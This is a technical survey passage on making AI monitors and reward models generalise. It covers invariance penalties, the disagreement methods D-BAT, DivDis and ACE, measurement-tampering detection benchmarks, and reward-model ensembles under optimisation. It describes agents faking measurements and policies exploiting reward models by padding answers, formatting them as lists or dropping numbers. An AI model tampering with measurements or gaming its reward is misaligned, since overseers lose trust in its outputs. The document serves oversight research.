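A useful set of environments must vary the proxy without changing what the label means. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that splitting a dataset randomly in two doesn't help, because both halves follow the same distribution, and that splitting on an arbitrary variable can create new spurious correlations.

Annotator groups are easy to identify, but they may disagree about what counts as hateful or helpful. The intended feature would then vary between environments as well, and the penalty would discourage the model from using it.

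Prompt sources, such as forums whose posts researchers collected with different keyword lists, seem more promising. But the weak results with genres of writing suggest that sources can differ a lot in topic and style without differing in the relevant proxy.

Using policy checkpoints as environments would address optimisation-induced shift most directly. Longer answers may be better early in training, but the policy may later learn to pad its answers, so that length predicts quality less well. Preferences collected at both stages would show that this relationship is unstable. However, this requires new human labels at each stage, and the next policy could exploit a cue that no earlier one had used.

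If the environments are unlabelled, an algorithm can try to infer them. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) describes ZIN, which infers them from auxiliary information about each example. The choice of auxiliary information then matters as much as the choice of environments does when they are labelled.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) used prompt formats as environments in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, though they trained a policy rather than a monitor. They put the same request into a multiple-choice question, which a program can grade reliably, and into open-ended prompts, including jailbreak templates, which have to be graded by a less reliable judge.

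They show that a symmetric penalty on performance differences can make a model worse. If the average loss is 0.1 on multiple-choice questions and 0.5 on open-ended prompts, the model can close the gap by getting worse at the multiple-choice questions. Their alternative holds the multiple-choice result fixed as a target and adjusts only the open-ended behaviour. They report a 12.71% improvement in accuracy across versions of the same task and a 33.49% improvement in consistency on new distributions. A monitor trained on a mixture of expert labels and cheap automatic ones would have the same problem.

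*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) combines labelled preferences from one domain with unlabelled data from another. In one test, the model had to find the odd one out among five foods. In training, four of the five were always fruit, so "not a fruit" was a perfect rule, but it was useless for lists of vegetables. An ordinary reward model often did no better than chance on the new categories, while the paper's method learned the intended rule. The test was small and synthetic, and the improvement came from unlabelled data from the new domain, which gradient-agreement penalties do not use.

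### Proxies that every environment shares

All these penalties fail if the proxy is equally reliable in every training environment. Suppose the identity term matched the label 90% of the time on both forums. Its gradient would be −0.40 on each, so the AND-mask would keep it. The dot product that Fish maximizes would rise from 0.05 to 0.25. The gradient variances would match, and a detector using only the term could bring IRM's penalty to zero with a confidence of 0.9. The penalties would favor the identity term over the meaning of the post.

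*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* varied how much the shortcut's strength differed between the two environments. Even a small difference often helped IRM, and larger ones tended to help more. With no difference, IRM reduces to ordinary training, and adding more environments with the same shortcut strength would not change this.

In measurement tampering, the training environments seem likely to share a proxy. If the training data contain only honest measurements, trusting the sensors works in every environment, whether developers divide the data by task, prompt source or policy checkpoint. A developer with enough labelled examples of tampering to expose the proxy could include them in ordinary training instead.

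## Forcing hypotheses to disagree on unlabelled data

Disagreement penalties can sometimes expose a proxy that works equally well in every training environment, because they also use unlabelled examples from the new distribution, where the proxy and the intended feature may predict different labels. For instance, a developer who trained a hate speech detector on posts found by keyword search could collect a few thousand unlabelled messages from the platform where the detector will run.

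The developer then trains two or more hypotheses, each a classifier that represents one possible rule. If one hypothesis flags "As a Muslim woman, I agree", the penalty pushes another not to flag it, ideally by making it rely on meaning instead of identity terms. Afterwards, someone has to decide which hypothesis to keep.

### Why the disagreement has to be on new data

Every training example has a known answer, so hypotheses that disagree about one can't all be right. They are therefore made to disagree on unlabelled data, although using the training data would be simpler.

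Suppose two detectors each give the correct label a probability of 0.99. The loss of their averaged prediction is 0.01. They can only become more diverse if at least one becomes less confident. If one drops to 0.6, the average is 0.795 and the loss rises to 0.23.

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, measured how often this kind of trade-off is worthwhile. They trained 574 ensembles of image classifiers, using four methods of encouraging or discouraging diversity. Encouraging diversity improved 73% of the 86 ensembles of small networks. It made 61% of the 134 ensembles of large networks worse and had no significant effect on another 29%. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs, the strongest setting lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 70.2%.

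Their explanation is that large networks are already confident and correct on most examples. An ordinary ensemble would have correctly classified most of the examples on which the penalty increased diversity the most. The penalty also did less harm to classifiers trained to be less confident, which supports this explanation. A monitor fine-tuned from a language model probably behaves more like the large networks than the small ones.

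The diversity can also be fake. Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, define diversity as the average loss of the individual models minus the loss of their averaged prediction. Suppose two models both correctly predict the number 10. Now add $c$ to one prediction and subtract $c$ from the other. The average is still 10, but each model has a squared error of $c^2$, so the diversity is also $c^2$. If training minimizes the average individual loss minus $\beta$ times the diversity, the objective is

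$$c^2 - \beta c^2 = (1-\beta)\,c^2$$

With $\beta = 0$ (independent training), the best $c$ is zero. With $\beta = 1$ (training the averaged prediction directly), every $c$ is equally good. With $\beta > 1$, the objective falls without limit as $c$ grows. The two models rely on exactly the same features in every case.

Jeffares and colleagues call this learner collusion and found signs of it in practice. On four regression datasets, removing each model's constant offset typically eliminated about half of the diversity in jointly trained ensembles. Leaving out some of the models at test time greatly increased the error, as one would expect if the models' errors had been cancelling each other out. On ImageNet, joint training was 4 to 14 points less accurate than independent training across eight architectures.

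Models can be trained to disagree on unlabelled data from a new distribution, because they have no labels there to match. But two models can give opposite answers on that data while relying on the same feature, so the form of the penalty matters.

### Three disagreement penalties

D-BAT, from Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, favours as much disagreement as possible. It trains one hypothesis in the ordinary way, then trains another to minimize

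$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}} - \alpha\sum_x \log\big(p_1(1-p_2) + (1-p_1)p_2\big)$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities that the two hypotheses give to "harmful" for an unlabelled message $x$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that their answers differ. If both give 0.9, this probability is 0.18 and the penalty is 1.71. If one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, it is 0.82 and the penalty is 0.20.

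The worst-case argument for D-BAT is that, since nobody knows the right answers on the new data, it makes sense to look for the hypothesis that fits the labels but differs most from the one already found. Pagliardini and colleagues train the hypotheses one after another because training them simultaneously was unstable.

Lee and colleagues object to maximal disagreement. A hypothesis that always gives the opposite of another's answer disagrees with it completely, but uses the same features. Their method, DivDis, instead makes the answers statistically independent. It trains several heads, which are small output layers on a shared network, and penalizes the mutual information between each pair of heads:

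$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_1,\hat y_2)\,\|\,p(\hat y_1)\,p(\hat y_2)\big)$$

The penalty is zero when one head's answer gives no information about the other's. Suppose each of two heads flags 500 of 1,000 messages. The penalty is zero if they have 250 flagged messages in common, so that they agree on 500 messages overall. It is $\log 2$, or 0.69, if they always agree or always disagree. An optional second term keeps the share of messages that each head flags close to a chosen value, so that a head can't reduce the penalty by flagging everything.

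ACE, from Daniels and colleagues, applies a penalty only to the examples that are most likely to divide the hypotheses. The developer chooses a minimum disagreement rate. With two heads, each training step then works as follows:

1. For every unlabelled example, compute the probability that head 1 says "harmful" and head 2 says "harmless", and the probability of the reverse. If the heads give "harmful" probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, these are $0.6 \times 0.7 = 0.42$ and $0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.12$.
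2. Select the examples with the highest probability in each direction. With 1,000 examples and an assumed rate of 0.1, that means 50 in each direction.
3. Train the heads towards those opposing answers as if they were labels, and apply no penalty to the other 900 examples.

The assumed rate starts at zero and rises gradually during training. ACE therefore amplifies small differences that the heads already have.

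Daniels and colleagues prove when each penalty is at its lowest possible value for the correct pair of hypotheses, one following the intended feature and one following the proxy:

| Method | Hypotheses that minimize the penalty | Disagreement rate at which the correct pair does so |
|---|---|---|
| D-BAT | Disagree on every unlabelled example | 1 |
| DivDis | Give statistically independent answers | 0.5, if each rule flags half of the examples |
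| ACE | Disagree confidently on a minimum share of examples | Any rate at or above the assumed minimum |

Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee training will find the correct pair. Training with no penalty meets it trivially, because it treats all pairs that fit the labels as equally good.

The disagreement rate that DivDis favours is lower when harmful content is rare. If each rule flags 5% of messages, independent answers differ on $2 \times 0.05 \times 0.95$, or 9.5%, of them. But independence would mean that only 5% of the messages the proxy flags are harmful. A cue that worked perfectly in training would probably do better than that on new messages, in which case the independence penalty would be too strong.

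### Choosing a hypothesis

When the correlation is complete, choosing the intended rule requires outside information. Lee and colleagues suggest that people label the unlabelled examples on which the heads differ most, label a random sample, or inspect which part of each training input a head responds to.

Labelling the examples that the hypotheses disagree on most is the most efficient option. If two hypotheses differ on 10% of messages, a random sample of 16 contains 1.6 useful examples on average and has a 19% chance of containing none. People can label random examples before training, however, which is an advantage. Lee and colleagues used 16 labels on disputed examples by default, and in some cases a single label was enough. In tests with complete correlation, DivDis with 4 labels did better than two fine-tuning methods with 128.

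A developer can also keep all the hypotheses and average their predictions. Pagliardini and colleagues point out that the average becomes uncertain where the hypotheses disagree. A monitor could send the messages they disagree on to a person, although at a disagreement rate of 0.1 that would be a tenth of all traffic.

### A worked example in two dimensions

*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* uses a simple example to show how D-BAT and DivDis depend on the unlabelled data. The data are points in a square. The intended rule assigns a point to class 1 if it is in the right half, and the proxy does so if it is in the lower half. All labelled points are in the upper left, where both rules give class 0, or the lower right, where both give class 1. The possible hypotheses are straight lines through the centre, with class 1 on one side. The first hypothesis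 has already learned the proxy, and the question is what the second one will learn.

At a disagreement rate of 1, all unlabelled points are in the upper right or lower left, where the proxy and the intended rule always differ. The two lines that disagree with the proxy on all of these points are the intended rule and the reversed proxy, which assigns the upper half to class 1. The reversed proxy gets every training label wrong, so D-BAT learns the intended rule.

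DivDis requires the hypotheses to agree on half of the unlabelled points. The line that meets this requirement and also fits the labels runs diagonally from the lower left to the upper right. It is correct on half of the unlabelled points, which is no better than guessing.

At a rate of 0.5, the unlabelled points cover the whole square evenly. The intended rule now agrees with the proxy on exactly half of them, so DivDis learns that rule. D-BAT's penalty is lowest for the reversed proxy, which disagrees with the proxy everywhere, including in the two areas with labelled data, and so misclassifies the entire training set.

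| Disagreement rate | D-BAT learns | DivDis learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The intended rule | A diagonal boundary |
| 0.5 | The reversed proxy | The intended rule |

Benoit and colleagues prove these results for a version of DivDis that trains the hypotheses one after another, as D-BAT does. The proof also assumes that D-BAT's penalty can override the training loss, which in practice requires a large $\alpha$. When they trained linear classifiers on 500 labelled and 5,000 unlabelled points, the results matched the proof at both rates. At rates between these two, the boundaries rotated gradually. A small neural network behaved similarly.

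For a monitor, the disagreement rate could easily be below 0.5. In the earlier example with 1,000 new messages, the identity-term rule and the true hate rule differed on only 100. D-BAT would penalize the correct pair of detectors for agreeing on the other 900.

### Experiments on images

Benoit and colleagues found the same pattern on the digit-and-vehicle images, with the digit as the proxy and the vehicle as the intended feature. D-BAT did best at a disagreement rate of 1 and DivDis at 0.5. At other rates, accuracy was up to 30 points lower. The researchers used strong penalties, but the pattern remained when they chose the best strength separately for each rate.

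The differences were smaller on photographs of celebrities, where the model had to classify hair colour and gender was the proxy. The figures are test accuracy in percent, and DivDis is again the sequential version:

| Disagreement rate of the unlabelled photographs | D-BAT | DivDis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.6 | 84.8 |
| 0.5 | 82.8 | 86.1 |
| 0 | 74.6 | 73.2 |

DivDis did about as well as D-BAT even at the rate where D-BAT did best, so a developer who can't estimate the rate might prefer DivDis's independence objective to D-BAT's maximal disagreement. The most important factor on this dataset was whether the unlabelled photographs separated the cues at all.

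The choice of pretrained model also had a large effect. Benoit and colleagues tried a range of architectures and pretraining methods on two datasets. One was a version of Waterbirds, which shows land birds and waterbirds on land or water backgrounds, in which the background always matched the bird in training. The other contained household and office objects in several visual styles. Using the second-best model instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points. No model was best on both datasets, and accuracy on ImageNet poorly predicted which models would do well.

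Adding hypotheses did not close the gap. On Waterbirds, D-BAT with the second-best model scored 57.1% on the worst combination of bird and background, whether it used two, three, four or five hypotheses. DivDis scored between 48.4% and 51.7%, with no upward trend, and its accuracy fell with 64 hypotheses. These tests always used the best hypothesis, so poor selection did not cause the gap.

The best model can also change with the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues built a training set in which three rules agreed on every image: the intended rule, one that a simple fully connected network tends to learn, and one that ResNet-18, a standard image network, tends to learn. They ran D-BAT with two sets of unlabelled images. In the first set, the intended rule always disagreed with the fully connected network's usual rule and disagreed with ResNet-18's half the time. The fully connected network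 scored 89.2% and ResNet-18 scored 56.7%. In the second set, the two rates were swapped, and the fully connected network scored 55.4% and ResNet-18 scored 77.0%.

This follows because D-BAT depends on a rate of 1 and its first hypothesis learns whichever shortcut the architecture favours. A developer who moves a monitor to a new base language model might therefore need different unlabelled data, even if the labels and task stay the same.

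### How ACE compares

Daniels and colleagues tested all three methods on six datasets with complete correlation, at disagreement rates from 0.1 to 1. They ran ACE with an assumed minimum of 0.1 (ACE 0.1) and of 0.5 (ACE 0.5). For the text dataset, BERT had to recognise whether one sentence contradicted another. In training, every contradiction contained a negation word and no other example did.

Averaged over the datasets, ACE 0.1 did best when the true disagreement rate was 0.1, and its accuracy fell as the rate rose. ACE 0.5 did best at rates of 0.5 and above and did poorly below that. DivDis peaked at 0.5 and D-BAT at 1, as the theory predicts. ACE therefore reduces the dependence on the disagreement rate but doesn't eliminate it, and setting its minimum too high seems to be worse than setting it too low. The researchers measured accuracy on both the intended feature and the proxy, using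 test labels to match each head to a feature. The results therefore show how well the methods separate the two cues, but don't show how well anyone could choose between the heads.

They also tested the original Waterbirds dataset, where some labelled training images already contradict the proxy. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background the model handles worst:

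| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7 | 51.1 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 | 33.1 |
| ACE 0.1 | 88.9 | 53.9 |
| DivDis | 91.0 | 67.7 |
| ACE 0.5 | 92.8 | 70.9 |

The gap in worst-group accuracy between ACE 0.5 and DivDis is small compared with the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 8.1 points for DivDis. ACE was clearly better at isolating the proxy. One of its heads identified the background with 90.7% accuracy, compared with 72.9% for DivDis. D-BAT did worse than ordinary training, although its worst-group accuracy rose to 50.3% when the researchers trained one of its hypotheses on background labels.

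ACE 0.1 barely improved on ordinary training here, so the assumed rate matters a lot. Daniels and colleagues suggest trying a range of rates and watching the loss on held-out data, which should rise once the assumed rate exceeds the true one. This rise was a strong signal on images that combine two objects. It was only a moderate signal on more realistic photographs, and they used knowledge of the test results to set the threshold for what counted as a rise. The method also requires many training runs.

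These runs need no labels from the new distribution. For ACE, the combined loss on held-out labelled and unlabelled data predicted test accuracy almost perfectly, so a developer could use it to choose settings. With invariant risk minimization on the coloured digits, a developer needed test labels to find good settings.

All three methods have another weakness, which is that hypotheses can fit the labelled data but disagree because of a feature unrelated to the task. Suppose the training posts contain no emoji, but 10% of the new messages do. One detector could flag identity terms, and another could do the same but reverse its answer whenever a message contains an emoji. Both fit every training post, and they disagree on exactly 10% of the new messages, but neither detects hate. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest penalising differences between the network's representations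 of labelled and unlabelled data.

### Detecting measurement tampering

The test closest to AI oversight is measurement tampering detection. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* recommends its tasks for testing methods that try to control how models generalise, and Daniels and colleagues used two of them. In each task, an agent acts and several measurements are meant to show whether the outcome was good. On the trusted data the measurements are always accurate, so a rule that checks the measurements gives the same answers as one that checks the outcome. On the untrusted data the agent may have tampered with the measurements, and about 10% of the examples are fake positives, where every measurement indicates a good outcome but the actual outcome was bad. The detector has to distinguish these from real positives.

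Daniels and colleagues trained ACE 0.1 and DivDis with small language models, one with 350 million parameters and one with a billion. They compared them with three other methods:

- One baseline learned from the trusted data alone.
- Another baseline predicted whether all the measurements would be positive.
- The strongest method was a probe trained to distinguish untrusted examples in which the measurements contradict one another from trusted examples. Such contradictions are often signs of a failed attempt to tamper.

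On the "Diamond in a Vault" task, ACE came within 1% AUROC (also called AUC) of the probe. On "Generated Stories", it beat the baselines by a wide margin but fell short of the probe. ACE did better than DivDis on both tasks.

These results are better than they look, because ACE did not use the measurements on the untrusted data. The probe needs failed tampering attempts to learn from. A more capable agent might leave none, but ACE could still work in that case.

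However, the benchmark supplied information that a developer might not have. The agent never tampers when the outcome is good, so the two rules can disagree only when the measurements are positive and the outcome is bad. Daniels and colleagues built this constraint into the loss. It also identifies the correct head without labels, because that head predicts a bad outcome whenever the two disagree. Without this constraint, someone would have to label disputed examples, and a person who saw only the measurements would label the fake positives as real.

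The assumed rate of 0.1, or 10%, also roughly matched the share of fake positives. If an agent tampered in only 0.1% of cases, 10,000 untrusted examples would contain 10 fakes, but the same assumed rate would force disagreement on 1,000 examples, at least 990 of them false alarms. A lower assumed rate would help, but ACE selects examples within each training batch. With 64 unlabelled examples per batch, as in the paper's other experiments, selecting even one example means a rate of about 1.6%. Rare deception would therefore require much larger batches or some way to concentrate suspicious examples in the unlabelled data.

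The benchmark's scores also depend on details of training. The probe reached 0.985 and 0.961 AUROC in these experiments but only 0.95 and 0.86 in the original benchmark paper, so ACE's 1% gap on the diamond task is not very informative. The results also don't show what would happen if a policy learned to avoid the detector, since the benchmark paper lists training a policy as future work.

### Where the unlabelled data could come from

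The simplest source of unlabelled data is the system's real traffic. Messages and transcripts are easy to collect, and they contain the combinations of cues that will appear in deployment. However, a developer can collect them only once the monitor, or at least the system it oversees, is running. Waiting for examples to appear in the traffic is also a poor plan if the monitor is meant to catch a rare catastrophic action.

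Developers can also generate the unlabelled examples. In one of their two-dimensional experiments, Pagliardini and colleagues did this by adversarially altering existing points, and D-BAT then found the more complex boundary that ordinary training had missed.

Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, use a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. Their method, DiffDiv, trains this model on the same completely correlated images as the classifiers. The model can still produce new combinations, such as a shape in a colour that it never had in training, but this depends on when training stops. If training stops early, the images contain many new combinations but don't look like the real data. After long training, they mostly reproduce the combinations in the training set. The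 useful images come from an intermediate stage of training.

For each dataset, the researchers trained ensembles of 100 networks to disagree on 3,000 such images, using five different penalties. Without a penalty, every network followed the shortcut. The table gives the largest share of networks that switched to another cue under any of the penalties:

| Dataset | Shortcut | Generated images | Real images that separate the cues |
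|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured shapes | Colour | 11% | 16% |
| Faces | Ethnicity | 23% | 38% |
| Celebrity photographs | Pale skin | 9% | 14% |

Scimeca and colleagues conclude that the method is enough to remove dependence on shortcuts. That seems too strong, because at least 77% of the networks in every ensemble trained on generated images still followed the shortcut. Average accuracy on data like the training data also fell in every case but one, and in that case no network had switched away from the shortcut.

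In an earlier version, *Leveraging Diffusion Disentangled Representations to Mitigate Shortcuts in Underspecified Visual Tasks* (Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2023), one penalty made 46% of the face classifiers switch away from ethnicity. But average accuracy fell from 93% to 59% on a two-class task, where guessing gives 50%. The researchers assigned each network to the cue on which it scored highest, so a network that had learned almost nothing could count as having switched.

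Still, the method needs only one or two good candidates if someone can identify them. The equivalent for text would be to have a language model write messages that mix cues in new ways, such as harmless messages with identity terms and hateful ones without. A developer who already knows which cues to mix could have the model generate messages with labels and use them in ordinary training. A disagreement penalty would be more useful if the language model produced combinations that nobody had thought to request. None of these studies tested that.

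### When the new data never separate the cues

If the proxy and the intended feature also agree on all the unlabelled data, the disagreement rate is zero and the correct pair of hypotheses never disagrees. On the digit-and-vehicle images, D-BAT and DivDis fell to chance as the rate approached zero, which Benoit and colleagues say is expected. On the celebrity photographs, accuracy was still 73–75% at a rate of zero, about 10 points below D-BAT's accuracy at its best rate and 13 points below DivDis's.

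The only safe setting for ACE here is an assumed rate of zero, which turns the penalty off. Any higher rate forces the heads to disagree on examples where both rules give the same answer. If the new data look just like the training data, the heads will probably show the problem by losing accuracy on held-out labelled examples or failing to disagree confidently. But if the new data differ in some irrelevant way, as with the emoji, the heads can disagree about that instead, and the loss can look normal. Labelling a few of the disputed messages might reveal the problem, if neither head's answers make sense.

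For measurement tampering, a rate of zero would mean that the agent never successfully tampered in the examples the developer collected. A more capable agent might start to do so later. The developer would have no reason to expect either of two hypotheses trained on the older examples to detect this, and would have to collect new examples after the agent's behaviour changed.

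## Ensembles of reward models under optimisation

Training moves a policy towards answers that the reward model overrates, so the policy keeps producing the kind of examples that disagreement penalties need. The usual defence is an ensemble, in which several reward models score each answer and the developer optimises a combination of their scores, hoping that an answer overrated by one member will get ordinary scores from the rest. This works only if the members make different mistakes, but in many ensembles they differ in little more than their random seeds.

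### Two ways to optimise against a score

Best-of-$n$ selection leaves the policy unchanged and picks the highest-scoring of $n$ answers. Researchers measure the resulting shift with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares how likely an answer is under the new distribution and the old one, on a log scale, averaged over answers from the new one. For best-of-$n$ it is at most

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

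This is 2.5 for $n = 32$ and 8.4 for $n = 12{,}500$, so the shift grows slowly while the compute required grows in proportion to $n$.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback changes the policy itself, usually by much more. It maximizes the average score minus a penalty of $\lambda$ times the KL divergence from the starting policy. Under the optimal policy, each answer's probability is its original probability times $e^{\text{score}/\lambda}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

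Suppose two answers are equally good and equally likely at first, but the reward model overrates one of them by a point. The overrated answer becomes 7.4 times as likely as the other with $\lambda = 0.5$, and about 22,000 times as likely with $\lambda = 0.1$. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives a general version of this result, in which the loss of true quality grows exponentially with the reward model's error and with $1/\lambda$.

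### Combining the scores

Several common rules turn an ensemble's scores into one number. Suppose five reward models score two answers. Four give a padded answer 2 points and the fifth gives it 7, while all five give a better answer 2.5.

| Rule | Padded answer | Better answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Median | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Minimum | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 1.0 | 2.5 |

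Only the mean picks the padded answer. But if all five models gave it 7 points, every rule would pick it.

Taking the median or the minimum also requires scores on a common scale, which the Bradley-Terry loss does not ensure. If one member scored every answer to some prompt 10 points lower than the others did, the minimum would always come from that member, and the ensemble would act as a single model for that prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by adding a small term to the loss, the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls the scores towards zero.

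### Positive results with synthetic labels

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested whether ensembles prevent overoptimisation, which occurs when the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls. Having people measure true quality would have been expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 7 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. The researchers then trained much smaller reward models, most with 44 million parameters, on those labels and used the gold model again to judge the final answers. In some experiments they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

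Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds, which determined the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples. To combine their scores, the researchers tried the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

In best-of-$n$ selection with up to 12,500 answers, ensembles raised the final gold score above that of the average single model by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy labels. With noisy labels, averaging the ensemble's scores still led to overoptimisation, but using either of the two conservative rules did not.

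Overoptimisation was harder to eliminate in reinforcement learning, where the conservative rules only reduced it unless they were combined with a KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times stronger, which noticeably lowered the final score. With noisy labels, optimising the policy against the ensemble's mean increased the variance between members about 2.5-fold, while penalising variance in the objective limited the increase to about 20%. So the policy had been exploiting errors that the members did not share, and the variance penalty largely stopped it.

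Ensembles of four and five members performed about equally well, and the gains persisted with reward models of 1.3 billion parameters.

However, the setup favours ensembles in two ways. First, randomly reversed labels are unrelated to length, tone or any other cue, so they create no new proxy for all the members to learn, whereas real annotators' mistakes are often systematic. Second, the gold model defines quality, so if it scored long answers too highly, a policy that wrote longer answers would appear to improve.

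### Twenty-five reward models with nearly equal accuracy

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences for two of their three tasks, and varied the pretraining seed as well as the fine-tuning seed. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

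The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts, continuing a conversation as a helpful assistant, and summarising news articles without adding unsupported claims. For the news task, the reward models learned from labels on whether one text follows from another.

The 25 models had almost the same accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution. At the largest size, their average accuracy on Reddit summaries was 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The standard deviation was at most 1.2 points for any task and size.

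The models' scores differed more under optimisation. In one test, a 3-billion-parameter model picked the best of 64 summaries, and the other models scored its choice. Selection improved the average summary by 2.21 points on the picking model's own scores, 1.96 points on those of models with the same pretraining seed, and 1.68 points on those of models with a different pretraining seed. About a quarter of the apparent improvement was therefore specific to one pretraining run. The gap was similar for smaller models.

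Two reward models with the same pretraining seed ranked the same summary first out of 64 in 43% of cases, compared with 26% for models with different pretraining seeds. During reinforcement learning, the models' rankings of the policy's answers grew less similar, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

This is what D'Amour and colleagues call underspecification. It also suggests that pretraining determines much of what a reward model learns to rely on, so an ensemble whose members all start from the same pretrained model lacks the most useful source of variety.

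### How much the ensembles helped

Eisenstein and colleagues compared single reward models with two kinds of five-member ensemble. Members of a fine-tuning ensemble all started from the same pretrained model, while those of a pretraining ensemble each started from a different one. The ensembles used their members' mean score to select one of 64 summaries or 32 assistant replies. The table shows the percentage of selected answers that scored higher than an answer from the starting policy on a larger T5 reward model.

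| Task and reward model size | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 220 million | 68.5 | 70.0 | 72.1 |
| Reddit summaries, 770 million | 79.2 | 81.4 | 85.0 |
| Reddit summaries, 3 billion | 85.3 | 87.3 | 90.0 |
| Assistant replies, 220 million | 72.7 | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| Assistant replies, 770 million | 75.9 | 77.6 | 79.2 |
| Assistant replies, 3 billion | 77.9 | 80.5 | 81.6 |

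Pretraining ensembles did best in every row, but a larger single model was often as good. On summaries, one model with 3 billion parameters did about as well as five separately pretrained models with 770 million each, or 3.85 billion in total. On assistant replies, the five smaller models did slightly better.

The evaluator had learned from the same preference data as the ensembles, so it could share their errors. To check this, the researchers repeated the comparison at the largest model size with a different evaluator, PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen this data. Both kinds of ensemble still beat single models in best-of-$n$ selection. The advantage of pretraining ensembles over fine-tuning ensembles was statistically significant for summaries but not for assistant replies.

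In reinforcement learning, the ensembles delayed the decline in the T5 evaluator's score. With the smallest reward models on the assistant task, weakening the KL penalty from 0.1 to 0.025 lowered the score from 1.43 to −0.35 for single models and from 1.50 to 0.04 for fine-tuning ensembles. For pretraining ensembles, the score rose from 1.51 to 1.75 and then fell to 1.22. With the largest reward models, the pretraining ensemble's score was still rising at the weakest penalty. But evaluation with PaLM 2 showed more overoptimisation than evaluation with T5, so these scores may be too favourable.

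The choice of rule made little difference. For the largest pretraining ensembles on summaries, the mean won 90.0% of the time, the mean minus the standard deviation 89.5%, the median 88.9% and the minimum 88.3%. This seems to contradict Coste and colleagues, who found that conservative rules were better. Model size may explain part of the difference. Conservative rules also did slightly better on summaries with the 220-million-parameter models, and most of Coste and colleagues' reward models were even smaller and were trained on noisy labels. Such models probably make more errors that the other ensemble members don't share, which a penalty on disagreement can catch.

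### Cues that every member overrated

Eisenstein and colleagues also looked at what the policies wrote after reinforcement learning with 770-million-parameter reward models. They found several habits that the pretraining ensembles did not prevent:

- On the assistant task, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to roughly 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the post.
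- Summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary that makes fewer specific claims has fewer chances to be wrong.

In the preference data, preferred summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones, which gave the reward models some basis for favouring length. Their preference for lists is more surprising, because lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers. A developer who searched the preference data for cues that correlate with the label would probably have missed lists.

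Taking the minimum score or penalizing disagreement offers little protection against a cue that all the members favour. Suppose five reward models are trained on summaries of similar length and learn that longer is slightly better. They add 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points per extra 100 characters. For a summary 100 characters longer than usual, the average bonus is 1 point and the standard deviation is 0.14. For a summary 1,000 characters longer, the average bonus is 10 points and the standard deviation is 1.4.

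The disagreement and the length bonus both grow tenfold, so the mean minus the standard deviation rises from 0.86 to 8.6, and the minimum rises from 0.8 to 8. Under either score, the policy gains by writing ever longer summaries. Subtracting half the variance from the mean, as Coste and colleagues did in best-of-$n$ selection, would eventually stop this because variance grows with the square of the length, but the combined score would not peak until 5,000 extra characters.

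The members in this example all give higher scores to longer summaries, though by different amounts. Training data with only moderate lengths can't correct this, since no example shows that a very long summary is bad. Eisenstein and colleagues explain their results in a similar way. They say that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the decision boundary, where members often rank the answers differently, but optimisation can move the policy to regions where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong way.

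### What correlation does to an average

How much averaging helps depends on how strongly the members' errors are correlated. Let $n$ now be the number of reward models. Suppose each model's error $e_i$ has variance $s^2$, and any two errors have correlation $r$. The variance of the average error adds up $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances:

$$\text{Var}\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e_i\Big) = \frac{1}{n^2}\Big(n s^2 + n(n-1)\,r s^2\Big) = s^2\Big(r + \frac{1-r}{n}\Big)$$

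With $n = 5$ and $r = 0.5$, the variance is $0.6s^2$, so the typical error is only 23% smaller than a single model's. If the five models were independent, the variance would be $0.2s^2$ and the typical error would be 55% smaller. Adding models can't reduce the variance below $rs^2$, so with 100 models and a correlation of 0.5 it is still $0.505s^2$.

*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) derives the same kind of ceiling for accuracy. By its formula, if a single model is right 84% of the time and the correlation is 0.5, five models are right about 90% of the time, and adding more can't raise accuracy above 92%.

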